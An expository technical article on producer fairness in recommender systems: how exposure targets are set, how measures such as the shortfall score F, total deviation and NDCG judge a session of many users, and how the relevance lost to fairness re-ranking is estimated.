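# Recommendation quality and producer fairness: measuring the trade-off over a session of users

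## How recommenders share exposure among producers over a session of users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user of a service sees, such as songs on a streaming platform, products in an online shop or flats on a rental site. Producers, also called providers or creators in research papers, supply those items. They include artists, sellers, publishers and hosts. Users look at only a small part of what a service offers, so the choice of items also determines which producers they see, and some producers depend on that visibility for their income. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) give the examples of ride-hailing drivers who may go without income when an app keeps favouring other drivers, and musicians who may miss royalties because they rank too low.

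Producer fairness concerns how a recommender divides exposure among producers. One way to pursue it is to set an exposure target, which is the share or number of recommendation slots that each producer, or group of producers, should receive. Reaching the target can mean showing some users items that suit them slightly less well, so producer fairness can conflict with recommendation quality.

### From a request to the final list

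Large recommenders work in stages because a precise model cannot examine a whole catalogue while a user waits. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes a common design. A fast model first generates candidates, for example by cutting YouTube's billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. A more precise model then gives each candidate a relevance score, which estimates how well the item suits the user. Finally, the system re-ranks the scored items and shows the user about ten. Re-ranking may reorder or replace items to remove things the user has disliked, favour fresh content or improve fairness.

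The social network X (2026) has published the code of its "For You" feed, which follows much the same sequence. For each request, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and uses a similarity search to find posts from the rest of the network. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A neural network predicts how likely the user is to like, repost, report or otherwise react to each post, and the post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The system then lowers the scores of posts whose authors appear repeatedly, and selects the top posts. This adjustment changes which producers the user sees, but only within a single feed. Meeting an exposure target requires a count of the exposure each producer has received across all users' feeds.

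Re-ranking methods usually start from a candidate pool, the M highest-scored items for the user. Rio, Soare and Amer-Yahia (2025), in *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation*, treat the scoring model as a black box and use only its pool and scores, with M between 50 and 500. For example, suppose the pool holds five items with scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.60, the first three from producer A and the other two from producer B, and the list has three places. Sorting by score gives A all three places, with a total score of 2.64. Replacing the third item with the fourth gives B one place and lowers the total to 2.63. Giving B a second place requires the item scored 0.60, which lowers the total to 2.35. If B had no items in the pool, re-ranking could not give B any exposure.

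A platform can also intervene earlier, by altering the training data or adding a fairness term to the model's training objective. Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis, in *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*, explain that re-ranking is appealing for systems already in operation because it leaves the trained model unchanged. When fairness is part of the training objective, the model must be retrained each time the fairness target changes. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, try an approach between these two. They freeze the trained recommender and train a small additional network that corrects each relevance score before the system sorts the items.

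### Exposure and position

The simplest measure of a producer's exposure is the number of slots its items receive. Rio and colleagues use this measure for their recommender, which serves bundles (sets of items that go together), and they count every item in a bundle equally.

The top positions in a ranked list attract most of the attention, so many researchers weight each position accordingly. Li and colleagues use a logarithmic weight that is standard in search engine evaluation. An item at position j receives 1/log₂(1 + j), which gives 1, 0.63 and 0.50 for the first three positions. A producer's exposure is then the sum of these weights over all its items and all users. Biega and colleagues use two steeper curves. In one, each position gets half the attention of the position above it, and positions after the fifth get none. In the other, the top position gets all the attention, which fits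 an app that offers a passenger one driver at a time.

The table converts these weights into shares of the total exposure that a five-item list has to give.

| Position | Every slot equal | Logarithmic | Halving | Top place only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33.9% | 51.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 21.4% | 25.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 17.0% | 12.9% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 14.6% | 6.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 0% |

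A producer who always comes fifth has a fifth of the exposure by one measure and about a thirtieth by another. A recommender can therefore meet an exposure target under one weighting of positions and miss it badly under another. Platforms can estimate realistic weights from their own click records, but *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items which stand out visually draw more attention than their position predicts.

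### Why ranking by relevance concentrates exposure

Attention falls steeply down a list even where relevance hardly changes. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate this with six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by score puts the men in the top three places. The average gap in relevance is 0.03, or about 4%. With logarithmic weights, however, the men's exposure adds up to 2.13 and the women's to 1.17, which is 45% less. (The paper's text says 30%, but its own formula gives the larger figure.)

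Repeating a ranking widens the gap in exposure between producers. If two sellers' items score 0.80 and 0.79 for every user and the page has one slot, then after 1,000 users the higher-scored seller has appeared 1,000 times and the other has not appeared at all. When Biega and colleagues repeated a single relevance ranking thousands of times, the accumulated difference between the attention people received and the attention their relevance justified also grew, by a constant amount with every list. Personal scores reduce the effect because users prefer different things, but they don't remove it. When Rio and colleagues trained a standard model on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, popular films generally received higher scores.

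Feedback adds to this over time. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, describe a loop in which the system recommends a popular item, people try it and rate it, the item looks more popular in the data, and the system recommends it more often. Shafiloo and colleagues add that a model can estimate the relevance of popular items more accurately because it has more data on them. Some of a producer's lead in relevance scores may therefore come from earlier exposure, and ranking by those scores gives the producer more exposure again.

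### Who sets exposure targets

Rio and colleagues write a target as a list of shares, one for each producer group, that add up to 100%. The shares can come from several sources. A producer may have paid for them, as in a promoted-listings scheme, where a seller buys a number of appearances that the recommender has to deliver. A contract could create a similar duty without a price per listing. For instance, a music service might promise a record label a minimum share of the slots in its playlists.

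A legal requirement would work the same way. Rio and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a platform that must show a certain proportion of domestic products. In one experiment, they group phones and accessories sold on Amazon by the producer's country of origin, because American producers supply most of them. There have also been actual legal disputes over exposure, though not over quotas of this kind. Singh and Joachims mention the European Union's antitrust fine on Google.

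Finally, a platform may want to help less popular producers for its own reasons. Shafiloo and colleagues warn that exposure inequality can discourage producers from taking part and make a marketplace less diverse. On MovieLens, Rio and colleagues grouped films with fewer than 20,000 votes on the film database IMDb so that the recommender could give the group a set share.

When an exposure target is paid for or contractual, the deal sets the number. A platform acting on its own initiative has to choose one, and reasonable principles lead to very different numbers. Li and colleagues give every producer an equal share by default and allow shares in proportion to catalogue size as an alternative. Two producers with 900 and 100 songs would each get 50% under the default, but 90% and 10% under the alternative. Biega and colleagues prefer attention in proportion to relevance, so the target changes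 as new users arrive with new preferences. Measurement can establish whether a recommender reached its target, but not whether the target was fair.

### Sessions of many users

An exposure target applies to many users together, so a session here means a sequence of different users whom the recommender serves one after another while the platform adds up each producer's exposure. The word more commonly refers to one person's visit. Ekstrand and colleagues use it for the series of queries or page views through which somebody pursues a need, and X's code has a filter that removes posts it has "already served in session". Thirty listeners who each open the app once make up a session as defined here, while one listener who skips through thirty songs has a session only in the common sense.

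The horizon is the number of users, or the length of time, after which the platform checks whether the target has been met. Rio and colleagues use a horizon of 500 users in one experiment. At six items per user, that makes 3,000 slots, so a group with a target of 10% should have 300 of them by the end. The group may fall behind and catch up later, but the recommender has to give each user a list on arrival, with no information about who will come next, and it can't change a list after the user has seen it.

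A single short list cannot meet such a target. In a list of six, one slot is 17% of the total, so a group with a 10% target gets either nothing or too much. Over ten users, the target is exactly six slots out of sixty, and the recommender can place most of them with users whom the group's items suit. Exposure also depends on position, and Ekstrand and colleagues point out that a place in a ranking is a rival good, meaning that only one item can occupy it. When two items are equally relevant, one must still rank below the other, and under logarithmic weights the item in second place receives 37% less exposure than the item in first. Swapping them for the next user gives them equal exposure over the two lists.

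The number of lists needed to even out exposure depends on how many producers deserve a share. Biega and colleagues simulated 100 equally relevant people and gave all the attention to the top place. Accumulated unfairness returned to zero every 100 lists, when each person had come first once per cycle. With real Airbnb listings, the methods that reordered freely also took as many lists per cycle as there were listings, 1,728 in Geneva and 3,944 in Boston. In data from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, each author appeared in only a few rankings, and evening out attention took longer. An exposure target for a handful of producer groups is therefore far easier to judge over a few hundred users than a target for every individual producer.

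### The two papers of 2018

Until 2018, most research on fair rankings set quotas for the make-up of the top of a list. Singh and Joachims instead treated exposure itself as the scarce resource. Their method first computes the probability with which each item should appear in each position, maximising expected relevance while keeping the groups' expected exposure within a fairness rule. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The method then breaks the table of probabilities down into a set of ordinary rankings, each with its own probability, and randomly draws one to show. In a version of the job-seeker example, two rankings were enough to give men and women equal exposure on average. Working in parallel, Biega and colleagues developed a system that records the attention and relevance each person or item has accumulated. It reorders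 every new list to narrow the gap between the two, subject to a minimum quality for that list. They called the result amortized fairness.

The two approaches can divide exposure differently over a session of limited length. With two equally relevant producers, one slot and 100 users, a lottery with even odds gives each producer 50 appearances on average, but in about 27% of sessions one of them gets 56 or more. A running count gives each exactly 50. Rio and colleagues draw on both papers. They set shares for groups, as Singh and Joachims do, and compare those shares with a running count as users arrive.

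A platform that adopts an exposure target needs to know whether each group received its share by the horizon, how much relevance users lost compared with the lists they would otherwise have seen, and whether the method can compute each list while the user waits. Rio and colleagues measure all three, and improving one can worsen another. For example, a larger candidate pool can improve the lists by giving a re-ranking method more items to choose from, but their exact method then takes much longer to compute each list.

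## Measuring whether exposure targets are met

At the end of a session, a platform can compare the exposure each producer group received with the exposure it was due. The assessment depends on the kind of target and on the formula that combines the groups' results into one score, so two reasonable formulas can lead to different conclusions about the same session.

### Kinds of target

The possible targets differ widely for the Amazon data on phones and accessories, grouped by country of origin. Rio and colleagues kept 1,290 products, of which 793 came from American brands, 179 from Japanese, 176 from Chinese and 142 from South Korean. The table shows how many of the 3,000 slots in a session each group would be due.

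| Kind of target | China | Japan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares (20/20/10/50%) | 600 | 600 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Equal exposure | 750 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Proportional to catalogue size | 409 | 416 | 330 | 1,844 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 300 | 300 or more | 300 or more | 300 or more | 300 or more |

Rio and colleagues tested the fixed shares in the table, among others. *FARE* (Chinta, Tran and Katukuri, 2026), a JPMorganChase paper on ranking financial content, mentions each category's revenue, as well as contracts, as a possible basis for such shares. Equal exposure is the special case in which every group has the same fixed share.

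*TFROM* (Wu, Cao et al., 2021) uses targets proportional to merit as well as targets proportional to catalogue size. Under the merit target, a producer's exposure must be proportional to the sum of the relevance scores of all its items for all users. Because this is a sum, a large catalogue can make up for low scores. A producer with 100 items that average 0.4 has the same target as one with 50 items that average 0.8. Merit targets also depend on the model, so retraining it can change them.

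A guaranteed minimum differs from the other targets because the guarantees need not use up every slot. Four guarantees of 300 slots each leave 1,800 slots that the recommender can fill by relevance alone. The other targets add up to 100% of the slots, so when one group exceeds its target, at least one other group falls short.

Finally, a platform can aim for the best outcome for the worst-off producer without fixing a number in advance. Chinta and colleagues describe P-MMF, a 2023 re-ranking method that takes this approach. It maximises the exposure of the worst-off provider, relative to weights the platform chooses, and excludes providers that have reached a ceiling. Suppose users' candidate pools contain enough South Korean products to fill only 400 slots. The group is then 350 slots short of an equal-exposure target, but if 400 slots is the best available outcome, the platform has met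 its max-min goal.

### Four measures

Let ρₖ be the target share of group k and Eₖ the share it actually receives. Rio and colleagues start from each group's relative shortfall, which is the missing exposure as a fraction of the target. A group with a target of 20% that receives 12% has a relative shortfall of 40%. Their fairness score F depends on the group with the largest one:

F = 1 − max over all groups of max(0, (ρₖ − Eₖ) / ρₖ)

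F is 1 when every group reaches its target and 0 when at least one group receives no exposure. The session meets its targets within a tolerance ε if F is at least 1 − ε.

Chinta and colleagues use the total absolute deviation, the sum of |Eₖ − ρₖ| over all groups, which counts both shortfalls and excesses. When the target shares and the achieved shares each add up to 1, half of the total deviation is the fraction of slots that would have to move from one group to another for every group to meet its target exactly.

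The natural measure for the max-min goal is any producer's smallest ratio of exposure to weight. Because the weights can be any positive numbers, such as catalogue sizes, the raw ratio is hard to interpret. If the platform converts both exposure and weights into shares of their totals, a ratio of 1 means a producer received exactly its proportional share.

The last measure is the share of producers that reach their minimum. Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025), analyses a version for individual items. In this version, the minimum is the number of slots divided by the number of items, rounded down. With 3,000 slots and 400 items, the division gives 7.5, so each item needs at least seven appearances.

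F equals the smallest ratio of achieved to target share when the target shares add up to 1 and serve as the weights. Let rₖ = Eₖ/ρₖ be this ratio for group k. The group's relative shortfall is 1 − rₖ if rₖ is below 1, and zero otherwise, so F is the smallest of the ratios, or 1 if they all exceed 1. They cannot all exceed 1, because their average, weighted by target share, is the sum of the achieved shares, which is 1. In an appendix, Rio and colleagues prove the closely related result that if every group receives at least its target share, then every group receives exactly that share.

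The two measures differ when the targets leave some slots free. If each of four groups has a guarantee of 300 slots and the worst-off group receives 450, the smallest ratio is 1.5 while F stays at 1. F is the better measure for a guarantee, since the platform owes nothing more once it is met, but the ratio is more informative for a platform that wants to raise the position of the worst-off producer as far as it can.

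### One session, two verdicts

Suppose groups A, B and C have exposure targets of 50%, 30% and 20%. In outcome one they receive 55%, 33% and 12%. In outcome two they receive 42%, 38% and 20%.

| Measure | Outcome one (55/33/12) | Outcome two (42/38/20) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest relative shortfall | 40% (group C) | 16% (group A) |
| F, or smallest ratio | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Total absolute deviation | 0.16 | 0.16 |
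| Groups on target | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Missing slots, out of 3,000 | 240 | 240 |

By total deviation and by the number of groups on target, the outcomes are equally good. By F, outcome two is much better.

The tie is correct for a contract that charges per appearance, because the platform owes 240 appearances in both cases and, at a uniform price, the same refund. For a contract that penalizes shortfalls beyond a tolerance, F is the appropriate measure. With a tolerance of 20%, outcome two passes because 0.84 is above 0.80, and outcome one fails.

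The contract would have to state that the tolerance is relative to each group's target. Chinta and colleagues formally define the problem with an absolute tolerance, so each group's share may differ from its target by at most a fixed number of percentage points. With a margin of ten points, both outcomes here would pass, and so would a session in which a group with a 10% target received no exposure.

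A platform concerned about small producers should prefer F to the total deviation. The same shortfall of eight percentage points is 40% of the exposure due to group C but only 16% of that due to group A. A group with target share ρ can lose all its exposure while the total deviation is only 2ρ, so a group with a target of 2% could disappear from the recommendations with a total deviation of just 0.04. When the target shares add up to 1, a high F also guarantees a small total deviation. The deviation is at most 2(1 − F), so with an F of 0.95, at most 5% of the slots go to the wrong groups.

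Counting the groups on target is too coarse for a session with three groups, because a narrow miss and a complete failure lower the count equally. The count is more useful to a platform with hundreds of separate contracts, which needs to know how many it has breached. Chinta and colleagues point out that their total also merges the violations of different groups, and they report each group's share alongside it. With three groups, the shares are as easy to read as any score.

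### Targets of zero

F divides by each group's target, so it is undefined when a target is zero. This can happen when a platform excludes a category, or when a merit formula assigns no merit to a group. The simplest solution is to leave that group out of the maximum, since a group that is due nothing cannot fall short. Any exposure it receives still affects F indirectly by reducing the share left for the other groups. With targets of 60%, 40% and 0%, and achieved shares of 57%, 38% and 5%, F is 0.95 and the total deviation is 0.10. If the platform has promised to exclude the third group, a direct check of whether it appeared is still needed.

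*Equity vs. Equality* (Tu, Su et al., 2026) compares providers in pairs, which avoids dividing by their targets. For providers i and j with gains Gᵢ and Gⱼ and targets yᵢ and yⱼ, it computes (Gᵢyⱼ − Gⱼyᵢ)² and averages this over all pairs. The squared difference is zero when both providers have reached the same fraction of their targets, and it can be computed even if one target is zero.

However, multiplying by the targets gives large producers more influence. For the exposure shares in the three-group example, the formula gives an unfairness of about 0.0011 for outcome one and 0.0015 for outcome two. Outcome one therefore scores as fairer, although the smallest group loses 40% of its exposure in it. A platform that adopts this formula to avoid dividing by zero may unintentionally reverse its ranking of two methods.

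Other measures become undefined when a producer's exposure, rather than its target, is zero. Rampisela found this problem in the usual formula for entropy, a measure of how evenly exposure is spread. The formula takes the logarithm of each item's share of exposure, which is undefined when the share is zero. On data from the music service Last.fm, the original formula failed for all seven recommenders she tested because each left out some items. Her corrected formula sums over only the items that were recommended. F is still defined when a group has a positive target but no exposure, and its value is then 0.

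### Very many producers

Setting a target for each individual producer creates a different problem because slots cannot be divided. With 3,000 slots and 2,000 producers, an equal share is 1.5 slots. The fairest possible session gives half the producers one slot and the other half two, so F is only 0.67 and the total deviation is 0.33. With 4,000 producers, at least 1,000 receive nothing and F is 0 whatever the recommender does.

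Rampisela studied this effect in measures of fairness for individual items. She showed that several of them cannot reach their best score when there are fewer slots than items, or when the slots do not divide evenly among the items. She corrects for this by calculating the best and worst reachable scores and rescaling the measure so that they become its end points. Her thesis does not cover measures for groups of items, such as F, but the same reasoning applies. In the example with 2,000 producers, a platform should compare its F with 0.67 rather than 1.

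The share of satisfied producers fails in the opposite direction when there are fewer slots than producers. With 3,000 slots and 4,000 producers, an equal division gives each producer 0.75 slots, which rounds down to a minimum of zero. Every producer then counts as satisfied, even if one of them has taken all 3,000 slots. Rampisela attributes the flaw to the definition of the minimum and concludes that repairing it would turn the measure into a different one. A platform can avoid the flaw by setting its own positive minimum or by choosing a horizon long enough to provide at least one slot per producer.

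The number of items that meet the minimum also depends heavily on where it is set. In the Last.fm experiment, recommending ten items to each of 1,859 users produced 18,590 slots for 2,823 items, so the minimum was six appearances each, an equal share rounded down. With the recommender that spread exposure most widely, 68% of items appeared at least once, but only 23% appeared at least six times. These recommendations would therefore look much fairer if the minimum were one appearance.

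F is also sensitive to chance when there are many producers. Suppose a lottery fills each of 3,000 slots independently and gives 100 producers the same odds. Each producer should receive 30 slots on average, but the unluckiest will typically receive about 17, so F will be a little below 0.6. Chance will also produce a total deviation of about 0.14. When a platform tests a randomised method, these values are a better baseline than a perfect score. With many producers, the distribution of all the ratios, including how many producers are within tolerance, is more informative than the lowest ratio alone.

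### Inequality inside groups

Using groups instead of individual producers avoids most of these difficulties, but it can hide unequal treatment within a group. Suppose a group of 20 small producers has a target of 600 slots. If one producer receives 581 slots and the other 19 receive one each, the group meets its target exactly and contributes no shortfall to F. If each producer was meant to receive 30 slots, F calculated within the group would be 0.03. The same problem could arise with the country groups in the Amazon data, where a recommender could meet the target for Chinese products by repeatedly showing a single brand.

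*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) shows how averaging over a group can hide differences between individual items' actual and target exposure. The paper's item-level measure squares the difference for each item and user, then averages the squares. Its group-level measure averages the differences within the group before squaring, so one item's excess can cancel another's shortfall. For a small made-up job market, the paper constructs six recommenders that have similar scores at the individual level but different scores on measures that group the jobs, the candidates or both.

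A session-level target is meant to let a producer's excess exposure to some users offset its shortfall with others. It is harder to justify offsetting one producer's shortfall with another's excess, because the producer with too few slots gains nothing from the other's extra slots.

A recommender could give well-paid and badly paid jobs their intended shares of exposure over all users while showing the well-paid ones mainly to men. F cannot detect this because it doesn't include who saw the items. Wu, Mitra and colleagues propose a separate measure that compares how much each group of users is exposed to each group of items.

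Rampisela measured how much group scores can hide differences between individuals, though among users rather than producers. In one example, she divided 912 users into groups of 11 and 901 and calculated the Gini index, on which 0 means perfect equality, for the quality of their recommendations. The index was 0.037 between the groups and 0.446 across individuals. She had picked the two groups by hand, so the size of the gap is not typical, but experiments with eight recommenders and three datasets also showed group scores hiding individual differences. The same calculation applies to producers, so a platform that sets targets for groups of producers should also check how exposure is distributed within each group.

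### The effect of position weights

Chinta and colleagues tested how much the choice of position weights alone can change a score. They used simulated click predictions for five content categories, each with a target of 20%. Every list showed all five categories, and only their order could change. Without any fairness adjustment, the categories' shares of the top slot ranged from 11.5% to 28.0%. When only the top slot was counted, the total deviation was 0.247 and F was about 0.58.

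The deviation of this unadjusted baseline dropped to 0.061 when they counted all five positions with logarithmic weights. It would have been zero with equal weights, because each category occupies one position in every list. On KuaiRand-Pure, a public dataset of short-video viewing, the baseline's deviation was 0.122 for the top position, 0.063 for the first three positions with equal weights, and 0.030 for all positions with logarithmic weights.

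A limit of 0.07 on the total deviation would thus require a major correction to the simulated lists under one weighting and none under another. A contract or rule therefore has to specify the position weights along with the target. It is also unsafe to compare scores from two papers that use different weights, even if both use the same formula. If the weights are uncertain, a platform can calculate its score under several plausible sets and see whether the conclusion changes.

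### What a fairness score leaves out

Even a well-defined score can be difficult to interpret. Rampisela found that some measures stay close to their fairest value even when exposure is highly uneven, which makes very different recommenders look almost equally fair. Measures also differ in scale, so a score of 0.7 on one cannot be compared with 0.7 on another. For the recommender with the widest spread on Last.fm, the measures on which higher is fairer scored the same recommendations between 0.13 and 0.76. Several measures are more useful for comparing recommenders than for judging one on its own.

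One measure in the thesis checks whether similar items receive similar exposure. Its result can change with the method used to determine similarity, even if the recommendations stay the same. Merit targets similarly depend on the relevance model. Two platforms with identical lists could report different values of F because their models assign different merit to the producers.

The most basic thing F leaves out is relevance. A recommender can reach an F of 1 by giving every group its target share of slots, even if those slots go to users who have no interest in the group's items. Rampisela gives the example of a system that shows niche films to a general audience, which makes exposure more equal but users less satisfied. Some measures combine fairness and relevance in one number, but she recommends measuring the two separately, because the combined measures she tested often changed only slightly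 when either one changed.

### Exposure and income

Producers usually want exposure for what it brings them, such as sales, bookings or readers. *Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls these benefits income and argues that exposure is an unreliable measure of them. News stories gain most from exposure soon after publication, and restaurants gain most when nearby customers are looking for a meal. The paper calculates a producer's income by multiplying its exposure at each moment by the value of one unit of exposure at that moment.

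Suppose two equally relevant restaurants each receive 1,000 appearances. One appears at dinner time, when 5% of appearances lead to an order, and gets 50 orders, while the other appears in mid-afternoon, when 1% do, and gets 10. With equal exposure targets, F is 1, although one restaurant earns five times as much as the other. The fairness rule that Li, Yang and colleagues propose would require income to be proportional to relevance over the whole series of rankings.

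Tu and colleagues raise a related objection, that producers have different needs. A new brand may value being seen, while an established brand may care mainly about sales. Their measure gives each producer one value for an appearance and another for a sale, and adds up the expected gains. Suppose a newcomer values an appearance at 1 and a sale at 2, an established brand values them at 0.1 and 10, and 5% of appearances lead to a sale. Each appearance is then worth 1.1 to the newcomer and 0.6 to the established brand. If every appearance is valued at 1, every sale is valued at 0, and the target is the producer's average relevance, their measure becomes the ordinary measure of exposure in proportion to merit.

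The main argument for exposure targets is that a recommender controls exposure but not income. Li, Yang and colleagues make this point themselves when they explain why income is hard to optimise. Orders also depend on prices, opening hours, stock and product quality, and a platform that promised equal income would take responsibility for all of these. A platform can count appearances from its own records, and a producer can check the count against what it paid for.

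Income targets also require information that may be hard to obtain. Li, Yang and colleagues used real advertising and e-commerce logs to construct the changing value of exposure, but they simulated the resulting income, so their experiments don't measure the gap between exposure and income on a working platform. Tu and colleagues suggest deriving the value of an appearance to each provider from its prices and costs, or from what it would pay for promotion. If providers report this value themselves, they have a reason to understate it, because a provider that gains less per appearance needs more appearances to reach its target.

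For a contract about appearances, exposure is therefore the right quantity to measure. The objection carries more weight when a platform adopts a target to protect producers' livelihoods, since meeting the target might not protect them. Such a platform could keep steering exposure and track sales or bookings as an outcome. It could also build the most predictable differences into the target, for instance by setting separate shares for peak and off-peak hours.

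## Measuring the loss of relevance

A platform that meets its exposure targets also needs to know how much relevance its users lose as a result. A figure such as "4% of relevance lost" depends on a quality function, which turns a list into a number, and on a reference list, whose quality counts as 100%. It also depends on a source of truth about what users want, which might be a model's predictions, users' later choices or their survey answers. Two studies of the same recommender can report very different losses if they differ in just one of these.

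### The quality function

Rio and colleagues recommend bundles, so their quality function covers how well the items go together as well as how relevant they are:

Q = (1 − γ) × average relevance score + γ × average compatibility of all pairs of items

The weight γ is 1/3 in most of their experiments. Relative quality is the Q of the fair bundle divided by the Q of the best bundle chosen from the same candidate pool without the fairness constraint.

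For one MovieLens user, the best unconstrained bundle had an average relevance of 0.90 and an average compatibility of 0.92, so its quality was 2/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 0.92 = 0.907. The fairness constraint replaced *Hamlet* (relevance score 0.88) with *A Time to Kill* (0.83), and *Good Will Hunting* (0.93) with *Some Folks Call It a Sling Blade* (0.87). This raised the number of films from the less popular group from one to three in the bundle of six. Relevance fell to 0.88 and compatibility to 0.84, which gives a quality of 0.867 and a relative quality of about 96%.

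Only a third of this 0.040-point loss came from relevance, and the other 0.027 points came from compatibility. On MovieLens, two films are compatible if they come from the same period and share genres, so the fair bundle lost most of its points because its films were less alike. Some users might prefer that. Rio and colleagues note that a platform wanting varied bundles can reward differences between items instead. If compatibility were defined as one minus the similarity, the same swap would raise quality from 0.627 to 0.640, although the best unconstrained bundle would probably change too.

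A ratio also depends on where the scale starts. The films in the unconstrained bundle score between 0.85 and 0.96. If every film in the pool scored at least 0.80, even the worst possible choice would keep about 89% of the relevance. Comparison with a random bundle, which Rio and colleagues include as a baseline, helps correct for this. Suppose random bundles had an average quality of 0.80. The best bundle would score 0.107 higher and the fair one 0.067 higher, so the fair bundle would keep 63% of the advantage over chance, much less than the 96% reported for the same six films.

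### The reference list

For ranked lists, the usual measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Research on producer fairness often calculates it against the model's own original list:

NDCG = sum of s/log₂(1 + position) over the fair list ÷ the same sum over the original list

Here s is an item's relevance score. *Guaranteeing Accuracy and Fairness under Fluctuating User Traffic* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) defines NDCG this way for its re-ranking method, BankFair. In the earlier pool, producer A has items scored 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, producer B has items scored 0.85 and 0.60, and the list has three places. The original list has a weighted sum of 1.885. Giving B the last place lowers the sum to 1.880, for an NDCG of 0.997. Giving B two places lowers the sum to 1.736, for an NDCG of 0.921. No list can have an NDCG above 1, because the original is already sorted by the same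 scores.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *P-MMF*, print this fraction inverted, with the original list in the numerator. Under the printed formula, the list with two items from B would score 1.086, and worse lists would score even higher. Higher NDCG is better in the paper's graphs, so this is almost certainly a misprint, but anyone who implements the measure from the paper should invert the printed fraction.

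When NDCG is computed from the model's own predicted scores, the original list always scores 1, however poor the model is. An NDCG of 0.98 therefore measures how closely the platform kept to the model's original ranking. Relative quality divides a bundle's quality by that of the best bundle in the same pool. If two methods use pools of different sizes, their percentages are fractions of different totals and cannot be compared without a common reference.

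Chinta and colleagues use a position-weighted click-through loss, which is the sum of the weighted differences wⱼ(sⱼ − s̃ⱼ) over all positions j. Here sⱼ is the predicted click score of the item at position j in the reference list, s̃ⱼ is the score at that position in the fair list, and wⱼ is a logarithmic position weight. If the scores are fixed, dividing the loss by the weighted sum of scores for the reference list gives 1 − NDCG. For the list with two items from B, the loss is 0.149, or 7.9% of that sum.

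For every list, however, their system draws each category's score at random around the predicted mean, with a wider spread where the model is less certain, so the reference list changes from one draw to the next. Given the five categories' unadjusted shares of the top slot in the simulated data, two independent draws from the same system would put different categories first about 78% of the time. In the paper's results, the main fairness method changed the top category in 79.3% of cases, barely more than chance alone would produce.

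Random draws also explain why the loss can be negative. A category with a predicted mean of 0.60 might draw 0.55 for the reference list and 0.65 for the fair one, which looks like a gain. One of the paper's learned policies had a loss of −0.32%. The paper also uses the same symbol for scores in the fair list and for scores after the fairness adjustment. If the calculation includes the adjustment, a boosted category counts as more clickable than the model predicts, and the loss comes out too small. Using the model's unadjusted means for both lists would avoid both problems.

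Chinta and colleagues call their measure a "model-based estimate" of lost utility, because no user saw the re-ranked lists. Relative quality and NDCG against the original list are also model-based estimates, since they are calculated as if the model's scores were correct.

### The source of truth

Most recommender researchers define NDCG differently. They hide some of each user's real choices from the model, often the most recent ones, and count a recommended item as relevant only if it is one of these hidden choices. The numerator is the sum of the position weights of the relevant items in the list, and the denominator is the largest sum possible for any list.

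The two versions can give quite different results. Suppose that in the three-place example, the hidden data contain only one choice by the user. The table shows the scores if the user chose A's third item, and if the user chose B's first.

| List | Relative quality, relevance only | NDCG against original list | Held-out NDCG, user chose A's third item | Held-out NDCG, user chose B's first item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
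| A, A, A | 100% | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A, A, B | 99.6% | 0.997 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| A, B, B | 89.0% | 0.921 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

Giving B one place causes almost no loss of relevance according to the model's scores. If we measure relevance by the user's actual choice instead, the swap either removes the only useful item or adds one. These cases partly cancel out over many users, and the average shows whether the swaps helped or hurt.

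*Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) reports accuracy of this kind for data from Last.fm. Before re-ranking, the lists from ItemKNN, a standard model, had an NDCG of 0.245, whereas NDCG against the original list would have been 1 by definition. Three fairness re-rankers lowered NDCG to 0.241, 0.181 and 0.119, or 98%, 74% and 49% of its original value.

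The results for the re-ranker that kept 74% also show how much the measured loss depends on the quality function. The hit rate, which is the share of users with at least one relevant item in their list, fell by only 3%, from 0.765 to 0.742. The mean reciprocal rank, which depends on how high the first relevant item appears, fell by 31%, from 0.484 to 0.333. Most users still had something they wanted, but they had to look further down the list for it. A platform could therefore report a small loss if its users read the whole list, but would have to report a large one if they look only at the top.

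Hidden choices are real behaviour, but the old recommender influenced them. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) points out that MovieLens ratings reflect the biases of the algorithm that was running when people gave them, and that nobody knows how the same people would have responded to other recommendations. A film that the old system never showed to a user is unlikely to be among that user's hidden choices, so it usually counts as irrelevant even if the user would have loved it. This penalises a fairness method for showing overlooked producers, which is what the platform wants it to do.

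Training a click model on randomly chosen items reduces the bias from a platform's usual choices. The short-video dataset KuaiRand-Pure includes impressions for which the app chose videos at random, and Chinta and colleagues trained their click model on these. However, few platforms are willing to show many random items, and a model trained on random impressions can still predict clicks incorrectly.

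### From lower scores to worse-off users

Suppose an exposure target lowers the sum of predicted scores by 4%. We can conclude that users are worse off only if we assume that the scores are accurate, that they are equally accurate for every producer, and that their sum measures user satisfaction. There is evidence against each of these assumptions.

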